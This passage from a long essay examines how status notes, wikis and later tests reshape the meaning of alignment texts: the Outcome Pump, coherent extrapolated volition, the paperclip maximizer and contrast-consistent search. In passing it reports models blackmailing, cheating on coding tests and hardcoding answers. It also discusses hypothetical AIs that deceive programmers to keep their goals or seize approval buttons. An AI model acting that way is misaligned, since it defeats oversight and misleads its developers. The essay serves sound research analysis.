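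Yudkowsky withdraws nothing, so this is a status note rather than a non-endorsement note or a correction. He also doesn't identify the people he is answering. Barnett couldn't tell whether he was one of them, and replied under the essay in case he was.

That exchange narrowed the disagreement. Barnett said he disputed only the parable's use in the larger argument. He described the problem it portrays as *outer alignment*, or whether the objective that designers specify matches what they intend. Yudkowsky objected that other people had invented this term years after he wrote the essay, and that he didn't accept the division it implies. In his account, the story illustrates that crisp physical conditions, such as distance from a building, will not express what you want, and Barnett agreed with that too.

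### Checking the note against the texts

The essay supports Yudkowsky's denial in the note. He never suggests in the essay that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and his line about a genie sharing its user's values is about what the genie wants.

MIRI's other writing also supports him. In a 2016 talk he described an AI with the goal of producing smiles. It asks its programmers, in English, whether it may inject people with heroin. They add a penalty for giving people drugs, so it considers changing people's brains to make their own opiates. By then it understands its programmers well enough to predict that they would object, and it behaves reassuringly to stop them from editing its goal. Soares warns in the abstract of his 2016 paper that even a machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

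The example isn't literally about AI, but pointing this out does little to rebut the critics. In the essay, Yudkowsky compares wishing to programming an arithmetic system one sum at a time and to hardcoding a chess program's moves, and he discusses what happens at "higher levels of genie intelligence". Early commenters assumed that the genie stood for AI, and one wrote that the lessons about genies were "supposed to be applied to artificial intelligences". According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky reused the example in a 2011 paper and attributed the problem to the agent's utility function. That paper is evidence against reading the essay as unrelated to AI, but it also supports his claim that he was worried about what the machine would want.

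The note is weakest on specification, which it never mentions even though the essay shows at length that you cannot write your wish down. The strongest passage Barnett cites from elsewhere comes from Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed. Its entry on the complexity of value explains that building a nice AI is hard "because niceness requires a lot of work to specify", not because AIs naturally have nasty desires. That is very close to the view Barnett attributed to MIRI.

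MIRI's technical agenda, in the 2017 version that Barnett quotes, supports both sides within a few paragraphs. It describes writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form as "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". It also warns that a system clever enough to figure out the intended goals might not pursue them, just as humans who learn what evolution "intended" sex for go on using contraception. And it compares values to pictures of cats, which nobody can define by a rule but which a system can learn to recognize from examples. MIRI therefore saw an alternative to hand-coding values, but still thought that getting them into a machine would take serious research. It did not foresee that a model trained to predict text would pick up so much about them.

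Both sides are therefore partly right. Any critics who attributed the claim about understanding to Yudkowsky were wrong, but Barnett was right that MIRI's writers presented specification as a substantial difficulty. It was never the only difficulty, however, and Soares, at least, considers it the smaller part.

Two people who later reviewed Barnett's post criticized the note more harshly. One called it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI. The other argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's old essays in 2024 knows what they say better than someone who read them in 2008, and that this also applies to Yudkowsky himself. That is a sensible rule for deciding what a text says, but it doesn't establish what Yudkowsky believed in 2007. The note mixes these two questions by discussing the essay and MIRI's past views together.

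A newcomer to the page sees the note first, before the story. Barnett's post appears only in the very long list of links underneath, and his reply to the note is among the comments. An animated version of the essay came out in September 2023, before the note existed. People still cite the essay, and in March 2026 some linked to it in comments on posts about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes in ordinary English how its models should behave. Developers now write very long descriptions of what they want and count on the model to understand them.

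### Testing a framing premise by premise

Readers can decide whether an old argument still applies without settling what its author meant. They can write out its premises, mark the ones that depend on how people build AI, and check those against current systems. The table does this for the larger argument, in which the Outcome Pump stands for a powerful AI.

| Premise | Does it depend on how people build AI? | How it stands |
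|---|---|---|
| No short rule captures what people want | No | Holds, and Barnett accepts it |
| Designers write the goal down as an explicit rule | Yes | Mostly lapsed for language models, though developers still score coding work with explicit tests |
| The system looks for whatever scores highest | Yes | Pretraining does not work like this, but reinforcement learning pushes towards high scores |
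| It finds solutions that its designers did not consider | Partly, and on how capable it is | Holds in some cases already, such as cheating on coding tests |
| It may know what people want and not pursue it | Partly | Possible in principle, but people dispute how often training leads to it |
| Nobody can correct a mistake afterwards | Partly | Developers can still retrain today's models, and people dispute whether this will last |

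The third row is where Turner's objection applies, since a system that training has pushed towards high scores need not want a high score.

An argument may not depend on a premise that has become outdated. One way to check is to replace the premise with its opposite and see what changes in the story. Suppose the Outcome Pump contains a modern language model and sets each future's reset probability by how highly the model rates a description of it. The model would rate both the explosion and the broken neck very low, so the pump would no longer produce the failures that made the essay memorable.

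The Pump still selects the futures with the highest ratings, and these include futures in which the description is false or someone has tampered with the model. Yudkowsky put a similar case to Barnett, in which a human presses a button to approve of what an AI does. A capable AI might find that drugging the human or building a robot to seize the button works better than doing good. Barnett was more optimistic about supervision. He argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, and that developers can use AI tools without goals of their own to help check it. The premise about explicit rules is therefore necessary for the story, but not for every version of the larger argument.

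The complexity premise holds, but it may matter less than the essay's title suggests. If human values take *N* bits to describe and an AI's goals are a random string of that length, the chance of a match is 1 in 2ᴺ. At 30 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, that is about one in a billion. As a commenter pointed out in the argument over the note, people with no control over an AI's goals would miss even quite simple values. With full control, they could specify complicated values too, so complexity makes the difference when they have some control but not enough.

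One defender of the old argument imagined a scientist who wants to grow meat from stem cells and learns exactly which 500 gene variants the cells need. The list is little use if she can't edit the genome. Barnett's observation about GPT-4 is like that list. Someone replied that the comparison described the situation when Yudkowsky wrote his early essays, but that researchers now have several plausible plans for using what a model has learned to direct its behaviour. How much Barnett's observation should reassure us depends on whether those plans work on systems much more capable than GPT-4.

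### Has the argument changed?

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this version, developers train a network instead of writing down the AI's goal. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the resulting preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly unlike ours. This claim about training replaces the second premise in the table.

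Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, treat the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI catastrophe. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and by their own account critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They charge that Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated language models nor predicted that such capable ones would be so easy to make friendly, then maintained that their theory had been compatible with the evidence all along. Barnett and colleagues don't decide whether this is because the old claims were vague or because Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted them, but they argue that either way the theory only explains things after the fact.

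The list of premises supports part of the charge. A premise about how people would build AI is gone, and the conclusion is as grim as before. But the distinction between knowing and wanting already appears in the texts of 2016 and 2017, so it isn't a late invention, and replacing a failed premise with a better one is legitimate. Readers of the 2007 essay, however, can't see that a premise was replaced. In the note, Yudkowsky stresses what has stayed the same and doesn't mention what he and Bensinger failed to foresee about language.

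The book does cite some evidence about current models. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The book presents such cases as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all this behaviour is rare and distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. This reply is nearly as hard to refute as the theory it attacks, because models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something a human has done. A commenter on the EA Forum thought the question of alienness was a distraction, since a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

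Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that friendly behaviour reveals little about a model's motives, because developers trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this argument to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. That suspicion would be absurd largely because we have long experience of people who bring in cookies, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them.

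Barnett and colleagues make a better argument about evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which produced humans who like ice cream, a taste that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues point out that selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think upbringing is a closer comparison. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

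This is a reason to expect training to shape motives fairly precisely. But developers sometimes reward things they did not intend to, and precise training would instil those too. For example, a model that gets high marks for hardcoding test answers may be accurately learning what it was rewarded for.

The remaining dispute is over the last row of the table. According to the book, engineers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and their methods must work on the first try once it is. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which people can notice problems and fix them. They compare AI systems at this stage to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They also cite OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company found and patched faults. Patching works for faults that show up in use,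 but it would not work for the kind of system that worried Ziegler, which behaves well until it no longer has to.

Critics of the essay have mostly objected to its standard of evidence. One commenter on the EA Forum argued that there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviours only in very capable systems, so their absence today proves little, and that a valid chain of reasoning still counts. A LessWrong user reposted the text as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* to comment inline on possible errors. In an earlier argument about unfalsifiability, some people held that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. They argued that if optimists and pessimists predict the same observations until superintelligence arrives, neither theory is testable before then, and it is unfair to blame only the pessimists.

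But they may predict different observations. Before Højmark and colleagues ran their reward-seeking experiment, someone who thinks training instils the values developers intend could have predicted a different result from someone who thinks it instils something else.

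## Disavowals reported at second hand: extrapolated volition and the paperclip maximizer

Yudkowsky wrote the note on his 2007 essay himself, so readers at least know whose opinion it is. Readers have often learned about two of his other ideas from wiki pages edited by other people. One page reported that he had considered extrapolated volition, his proposal for what an AI should aim at, obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Another reports that many people misunderstood the lesson of the paperclip maximizer. Neither page cited a source for its claim. The first claim is a garbled version of something he did write, and the second is harder to check.

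### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a superintelligence should do once its makers can reliably give it a goal. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

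*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, extends this to everyone. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It acts on the wishes that most of them would then share.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If human wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely or call a programmer.

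Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for asking humanity what should replace it, whether another AI, a legislature or a constitution. He did not intend it to run the world forever. He complained that people who proposed a few great moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if they had picked the wrong ones.

### What he called obsolete

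About ten pages into the essay, Yudkowsky writes, "Yes! This essay is already obsolete!" He had been conflating CEV's purpose as an initial dynamic with its purpose as a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement under which people might be happy.

The rules about agreement suit a lasting arrangement, because people who live together have to compromise. They cause trouble in an initial dynamic because, if replacing it also takes a compromise, humanity may never get far from whatever the programmers chose. Yudkowsky pointed out that compromise is almost impossible to get rid of if people have to compromise on how to do it. He therefore made the rules optional, and the initial dynamic could include them only if they didn't get in the way of better ones.

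So he disowned part of the mechanism and kept the proposal. An update on the first page says that the text "isn't too far from the mark". But he wasn't firmly committed to CEV, since he added that he might scrap it entirely in 2005.

LessWrong's old wiki page, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned this into "Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after its publication in 2004." The essay as he had first written it was obsolete, not the idea itself. The timing is also slightly wrong, because his outburst is in the published essay. The wiki's next sentence correctly reports that he had conflated two purposes, but after the first sentence it sounds like his reason for giving up the idea. The page listed the essay as further reading without connecting it to the claim.

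Nine people edited the page between 2016 and 2023, according to its revision history on LessWrong. One repaired a dead link, and another added a reference to a thought experiment about blackmail by a future AI. In August 2020 an editor cut about 2,200 characters, and the next month Ruby added about 2,600. LessWrong's version of 13 February 2025 still contained the claim, still without a source.

### A search that stopped a page too early

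In a forum discussion, one participant wanted every mention of CEV to include a warning that its creator, Yudkowsky, had disavowed it almost immediately, and cited the wiki. Another replied that Yudkowsky had definitely not disavowed it and that the wiki contained no such statement.

The participants were looking at different LessWrong pages on CEV. The two pages had nearly the same name, but only the shorter one called CEV obsolete. The first participant found that page again and quoted it, but noticed that it gave no source. They couldn't remember where else the idea had come from, and conceded that "disavowed" was probably the wrong word. Another participant quoted the paragraph in the 2004 essay that introduces the initial dynamic, but still couldn't tell where the part about conflating two purposes came from. That part is about a page later, in the same section.

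These people knew Yudkowsky's work well enough to argue about it. A newcomer would be less likely to check. A link to the right section would have settled the question in a minute.

By then the claim had spread beyond LessWrong. In 2025 Wikipedia's *Coherent extrapolated volition*, which cited the LessWrong page, said that Yudkowsky had come to consider CEV outdated and had warned against conflating it with a workable plan for aligning AI. His original warning was against conflating two uses of CEV, so Wikipedia misreported even the part that the LessWrong page had right. The March 2026 version of the article gave an earlier date for his change of mind, placing it almost immediately after publication.

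The sentence is missing from LessWrong's version of 17 April 2026. In November 2026 the page still had no notice that it had ever contained the sentence. Deleting it was better than leaving it, but people who read the old version won't find out that the sentence was misleading.

### The page that defends CEV

The longer page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, comes from Arbital, the reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed. It presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if you are extremely confident that you can align it. It also responds to the worry that people's extrapolated wishes might not agree. Nearly everyone would prefer not to become paperclips, so the AI can act on that preference and let people choose their own pizza toppings. If a calculation found no agreement even about the paperclips, the most likely explanation would be that someone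 had defined extrapolation badly.

The page also argues that CEV should count every living person equally, because this is the obvious arrangement for people who don't want to fight over the future. A commenter objected that a rich person might prefer weights based on current influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. Equal weights would also sharply reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Someone replied by pointing to two newly added sections, but doubted they would satisfy the commenter.

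But Arbital recommends that the first advanced AI be a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited jobs, with CEV as a possible goal for the second. Yudkowsky did change his mind on this point. In 2004 he wanted CEV to be the initial dynamic, but he later came to think it far too difficult for a first attempt. Someone who reads only the 2004 essay needs to know this, and the old wiki sentence left it out.

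In 2023 Yudkowsky added a more serious reservation about the parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed. The page uses this model to explain how a small group with strong wishes could protect, say, animals. Representatives of different views bargain, and in the original version each has a random chance of becoming dictator if they can't agree. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Even if every other possible dictator would create Heaven, the expected value of a failure to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 for the rest of humanity. Since this is worse than getting nothing, the 1% can demand all the resources in return for not creating Hell.

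Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random dictator as a starting point, and added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways", meaning people without enhanced intelligence. This is much closer to a disavowal than anything he wrote about obsolescence in 2004, and it has his initials and a year. But it appears in brackets midway through a long page whose introduction still recommends CEV to anyone confident enough in their ability to align an AI.

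### Pages without dates

LessWrong's wiki combines pages from the old LessWrong wiki with pages from Arbital, a project that shut down in 2017. RobertM and three colleagues announced the Arbital import on 20 February 2025. The team worked with MIRI on the import and put CEV on its list of recommended pages. In the announcement, LessWrong also set a "substantially higher bar" for edits to good Arbital pages, especially those in a single author's voice. This protects Yudkowsky's wording from careless editors but also discourages people from updating the pages.

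*Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, LessWrong's introduction to the collection, dates the writing to around 2015 to 2017, so the arguments on these pages are about ten years old. But the only date LessWrong gives for any text on the imported CEV page is the year of the 2023 addition. The page recommends a Task AGI if AGI is "20 years out (or less)", and a reader who doesn't know when that was written could misdate the 20 years by a decade. In the forum discussion, one participant could only guess that the page was from about 2016.

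Other imported pages show a date, but it may not be the right one. LessWrong's *Arbital as single conversational locus* is dated 20 December 2016, which fits the text. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* is dated 7 October 2025 because someone edited it then, perhaps only to add a link to LessWrong's other page on the same thought experiment.

### Paperclips or squiggles

In the usual version of the paperclip maximizer story, the designers give the AI the wrong instruction. *Let's make paperclips!*, a blog post by the computer scientist Arun, describes a capable AI that is given the single objective of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns everything within reach, including what humans need to live, into infrastructure for making them. Arun calls this a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI.

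In September 2020 the older wiki page, LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, instead emphasized that a system can be very intelligent without sharing any human values. It illustrated this with an AI whose utility function values something nearly worthless. Paperclips were a deliberately silly example that nobody was likely to implement. The argument did not depend on how the AI got its goal.

By April 2023, LessWrong had renamed the page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The AI's goal was now to make molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, and a "Historical Note" explained that people had misread the story as being about a failure of outer alignment, in which designers specify the wrong goal. The intended lesson was about *inner alignment*, or whether a system ends up with the goal its designers tried to give it. In this version, the designers intend a different goal,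 but the AI's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans.

A language model's ability to understand what people mean helps prevent harm from careless instructions, but it may not help prevent an AI from ending up with a goal nobody asked for.

The note's first version stated what the original lesson was without attributing the claim to anyone. An editor later added "Yudkowsky has since stated", as the edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows. The new wording is more careful because it tells readers whose memory they are relying on. But the note doesn't give a quotation or a date, so readers can't tell whether he said it before or after critics attacked the other version.

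Editors also changed the page's attribution of the thought experiment, first from a 2003 paper by Bostrom to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to a post by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. In 2022 Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* still credited Bostrom. The attribution matters because Yudkowsky can settle what the example originally meant only if he came up with it.

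### What the early texts support

The 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is useful evidence because it predates the dispute. Yudkowsky mentions paperclips there only in passing. In his example, Fred has never heard of a solar system but still wouldn't want an AI to tile one with paperclips. Yudkowsky doesn't explain in the passage where such an AI got its goal.

Yudkowsky's other examples are more informative. In one, an AI trained to make humans smile "may acquire a utility function" that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI picks up a goal in training that nobody asked for, much as in the later account of the squiggles. Yudkowsky also wrote that without a technical solution, the designer's intentions would be "irrelevant to the outcome".

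Yudkowsky's inner reading therefore predates language models. But the example is not clearly an inner or an outer failure. If the designers reward the AI for pictures of smiling people, as in another passage of the essay, they have also chosen a poor training signal, which is closer to an outer failure. The terms did not exist in 2004, and Yudkowsky has since rejected the division they imply, so it is odd for the wiki to use them to report what he originally meant.

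The wiki page still gives the interpretation that its historical note rejects. Its list of similar thought experiments tells the smiles story the other way, with an AI whose goal from the start is the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness. Most of the page also still describes paperclips. It explains that human life and joy "are not specified as goals" and concludes that designers would have to program a safe AI with human values or with the ability to infer them.

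The Arbital page on paperclips, which lists Yudkowsky first among its editors on LessWrong, doesn't help either. It describes an expected paperclip maximizer whose utility function adds up how many seconds each paperclip lasts, so a million paperclips that last ten seconds are worth as much to it as one that lasts ten million seconds. These are ordinary paperclips, and the page doesn't explain how the AI came to have this goal.

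The early evidence makes it plausible that Yudkowsky was worried about goals nobody had chosen, but it doesn't show that he used paperclips to make that point or that people who tell the popular version have misread him.

### Relying on a wiki for an author's views

An unsourced status claim can wrongly discredit an idea or shield it from criticism. The sentence about CEV gave newcomers a reason to ignore an idea that people still defend, and the note about squiggles gives them a reason to dismiss criticism of the paperclip story as a misunderstanding. The EA Forum commenter who complained about a "simplified example" then repeated the note's explanation word for word, including "Yudkowsky has since stated". They also insisted that the thought experiment had nothing to do with actual paperclips, which the Arbital page contradicts.

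Wikis make this worse because readers expect them to describe settled facts. A signed note like Turner's is clearly one person's judgement at one time, but a sentence on a wiki has no visible author, and each editor who leaves it alone makes it look checked.

Deleting the sentence about CEV also left a gap. The shorter page mentions that CEV would be very hard to implement and that human values may not converge, but not that Yudkowsky ruled it out for a first AI or what he added in 2023. A newcomer would learn more from one sentence linking to both of his statements than from either version of the page.

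## Results that later tests weakened: two methods for reading a model's internal state

Later tests can change what an experiment's results mean, even when the published numbers are correct. This happened with two methods for reading a language model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) caused great excitement in the alignment field in late 2022, as did sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024. Researchers hoped to use both to learn things about a model that they could not learn from its answers.

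### How contrast-consistent search works

A model's activations may contain the right answer to a question even when the model outputs a wrong one, for example because the wrong answer is often repeated in its training text. Researchers can train a truth detector on the activations if they have enough statements labelled true or false. But people can't label statements about things that only the model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a method that needs no labels. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so they searched the activations for a direction that fits this pattern.

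1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". This is a *contrast pair*.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Normalize the "Yes" versions by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, then do the same separately for the "No" versions. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
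4. Train a *linear probe*, *p*(*x*) = σ(θ · φ(*x*) + *b*), where φ(*x*) is the normalized activations, θ is the direction, *b* is a constant and σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

Training minimizes the following loss, summed over all pairs, where *x*⁺ is the "Yes" version and *x*⁻ the "No" version:

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and two of 0.9 give a loss of 1.45.

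To answer a question, the probe averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), and an average above 0.5 counts as "yes". But probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This choice uses a little information from the labels and means that no probe can score below 50%.

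"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between those two. Most of its lead over asking directly came from one model, T5, where it scored 71.5% against 58.8%. The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, which had already been trained on most of the datasets. On T0, asking directly scored 90.5% and CCS scored 77.6%. CCS was less sensitive than asking directly to the wording of the prompt.

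### What Burns hoped for

In an accompanying forum post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022), Burns wrote that he would feel pretty optimistic about alignment if there were a method for making models honest that still worked on superhuman systems. A method that uses no human labels doesn't require people to be able to check a model's claims, so its success on today's models is some evidence that it will work on later ones.

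Burns anticipated the main objection, which is that a model trained on human text probably represents what a person would say is true, and CCS might find that instead of what the model itself "believes". He guessed that a model would have only a few such *truth-like features*, that researchers could list them all, and that one to three bits of information would then identify the right one. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so three bits pick one out of eight. One such bit could come from a question too hard for any human, for which the feature for human opinion should give a probability close to 50% and the feature for the model's belief should give one near 0% or 100%.

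He also listed things the paper did not show, including that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense and that CCS can detect a model that is actively lying. Some readers were less careful. An EA Forum post that also covers a lie-detection study from September 2023 listed CCS among recent alignment breakthroughs and described it as a method that "reads the truth out of a model without looking at the outputs".

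### Roger's experiments

By then Fabien Roger had published "What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find" (March 2023). He thought the research direction was promising but that people had become a bit too enthusiastic about it. He reran CCS on the models GPT-J and UnifiedQA with modified code, because the original release contained major bugs. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate.

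The basic result held up, and Roger strengthened it by showing that a single probe trained on all the tasks together was nearly as accurate as a separate probe for each task. But he found that untrained probes pointing in random directions also scored very well, partly because either end of the direction could be chosen to mean "true". CCS beat these random probes, but by a much smaller margin than it beat chance.

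On questions outside their training data, CCS probes also sometimes had a higher loss than a probe that ignores its input and always gives a probability of 0.4, which has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. They often rated both the "Yes" and the "No" version of a question as true, or both as false. They still answered accurately because they usually gave the correct version a higher probability. So CCS found useful information in the activations, but often without the consistency it is named for.

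Roger then tested Burns's guess that there would be only a few candidates. He ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% once the first direction was excluded, and was only slightly lower after 20 rounds. He concluded that picking out the right direction would take at least 20 bits, or about a million candidates instead of eight.

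This conclusion is too strong. A commenter pointed out that many directions can carry the same information, and Roger gave a simple example. If every true statement has activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate works as a detector, though there is only one feature to detect. His own data fit this explanation. Accuracy fell to about 50% when he removed a single direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Also, any two probes that are each about 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of the questions. The 20 directions may be 20 noisy copies of one truth-like feature, and the experiment can't be used to determine whether that feature is the model's belief or its representation of human opinion.

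A member of the original team welcomed the experiments in the comments, agreed with most of the post, and disputed some of Roger's interpretations.

### A proof that any feature will do

A team at Google DeepMind tried to build a deception detector with CCS but gave up. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, where they proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge.

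A probe could track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it begins with the letter A. It would set *p*(*x*⁺) to 1 and *p*(*x*⁻) to 0 if the question has the feature, and the other way round if it doesn't. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so the loss would be zero, the best possible. A probe that tracks the letter A would answer "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

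A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any set of answers, another probe has exactly the same loss and gives those answers. To construct it, replace each probability *p* with 1 − *p* for every question on which the original probe disagrees with the chosen answers. (Farquhar and colleagues proved this for a symmetrical version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

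The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. Still, Burns had argued that few features other than truth would have the right logical structure, and the first theorem removes that reason for trusting CCS. The feature CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and it could still be knowledge.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

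Farquhar and colleagues then checked what CCS finds in practice. They mostly used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each type of probe from 50 random starting points. They compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore consistency. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and *k-means* sorts the data into clusters.

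CCS, PCA and k-means were all good at telling positive from negative in a set of film reviews. The team then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, or chance level. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy.

This puzzled a reader on the Alignment Forum. A probe that simply detects "Banana" gives both halves of a contrast pair the same probability, so its loss should be high. A member of the team replied that CCS had learned a combination of the two words:

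| | Version that ends in "positive" | Version that ends in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with "Banana" | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt with "Shed" | 0 | 1 |

The two versions always get opposite values, so the loss is zero, and the probe classifies every banana prompt as "positive". Normalizing each column separately doesn't remove the pattern because both columns have the same average. The correct solution has the same form, with good and bad reviews in place of bananas and sheds, so it isn't clear how more normalization could remove one without the other. The reader found it surprising that a model would represent such combinations as directions. The team member had unpublished plots that supported it, but said it was speculation that this happens in many other settings.

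The next test was closer to real text, since nobody monitoring a real system would add random words to its text. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which the team had assigned at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may not represent Alice's beliefs and may only detect whether her "positive" or "negative" matches the one at the end.

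The third test avoids this problem because Alice doesn't give her opinion of the text in question. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic, correctly unless the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on company texts while staying accurate on the rest. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer. This is the best evidence that CCS can pick up a character's point of view, but also the least consistent result of the three.

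In a fourth test, the team used questions designed to attract common misconceptions, with no inserted distraction. Adding an instruction to interpret each question literally raised accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. If the methods were detecting the model's knowledge, the instruction shouldn't affect accuracy much.

### A result that replicates but means less

Roger and the DeepMind team both replicated CCS's good accuracy on ordinary prompts. But their results weakened the explanation for it, which was that CCS works because knowledge has a logical structure that other features lack.

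The original paper already contained evidence against this explanation. Burns and colleagues had also run PCA on the differences within contrast pairs, and it scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. They welcomed this because it suggested that truth is prominent in the activations and easy to find. In May 2023 Scott Emmons argued from the same numbers that most of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs and very little from the consistency loss. A commenter who agreed with him admitted that "the loss function had some mystique". Both interpretations fit the original results, but the banana experiment favours Emmons's, because PCA and CCS both switched to the new feature once it was more prominent than the review.

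In a poll, five of the DeepMind authors put the chance that CCS would not directly help with alignment at more than 95%, and the same chance for the wider class of methods based on consistency at 70%. The team's argument about the wider class is that a capable model will represent what many different people and characters believe, and each of those sets of beliefs will be about as consistent as the model's own. This is plausible, but the team did not test methods with stricter consistency requirements.

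A weakened interpretation is harder to mark than a failed replication. In their abstract, Burns and colleagues report accuracy four points above zero-shot prompting, and that number needs no correction. They also call the results an initial step towards finding out what models know "distinct from what they say". A useful status note would have to leave the accuracy figure alone and explain how later tests weakened the interpretation.

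### What readers of the original pages see

Neither the paper nor Burns's forum post has such a note. The conference page for Burns and colleagues has the original abstract, so a reader who finds the method there has no reason to suspect that two theorems and several sets of experiments bear on it.

The forum post has more links to related writing, but only below the text. In spring 2024, its list of links included nearly thirty posts and comments. Roger's post was fourth, and readers can at least see from its title that it assesses the work. The DeepMind team's post was not in the list.

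The most useful guide was a long comment written for LessWrong's review of posts from 2022. The reviewer, who spent about eight hours on it, linked to work by Emmons, Roger, Farquhar and colleagues, and others. They called the paper's results "somewhat overstated" and judged that CCS in its original form does not look particularly promising. They also praised the forum post as much more nuanced than the paper, and said it seemed a pity that nobody had reviewed the post before. Another commenter thought many people had dramatically overrated the results, partly because they misunderstood what the team had done.

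Redwood put the warning about its injury classifier in a prominent header. With CCS, critics wrote almost all the warnings, in separate documents. That worked reasonably well for people who were following the Alignment Forum at the time. A moderator there knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start working on CCS, and promoted the DeepMind team's post for that reason. Someone who opens the CCS paper years later is less likely to see the warnings.

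### Sparse autoencoders

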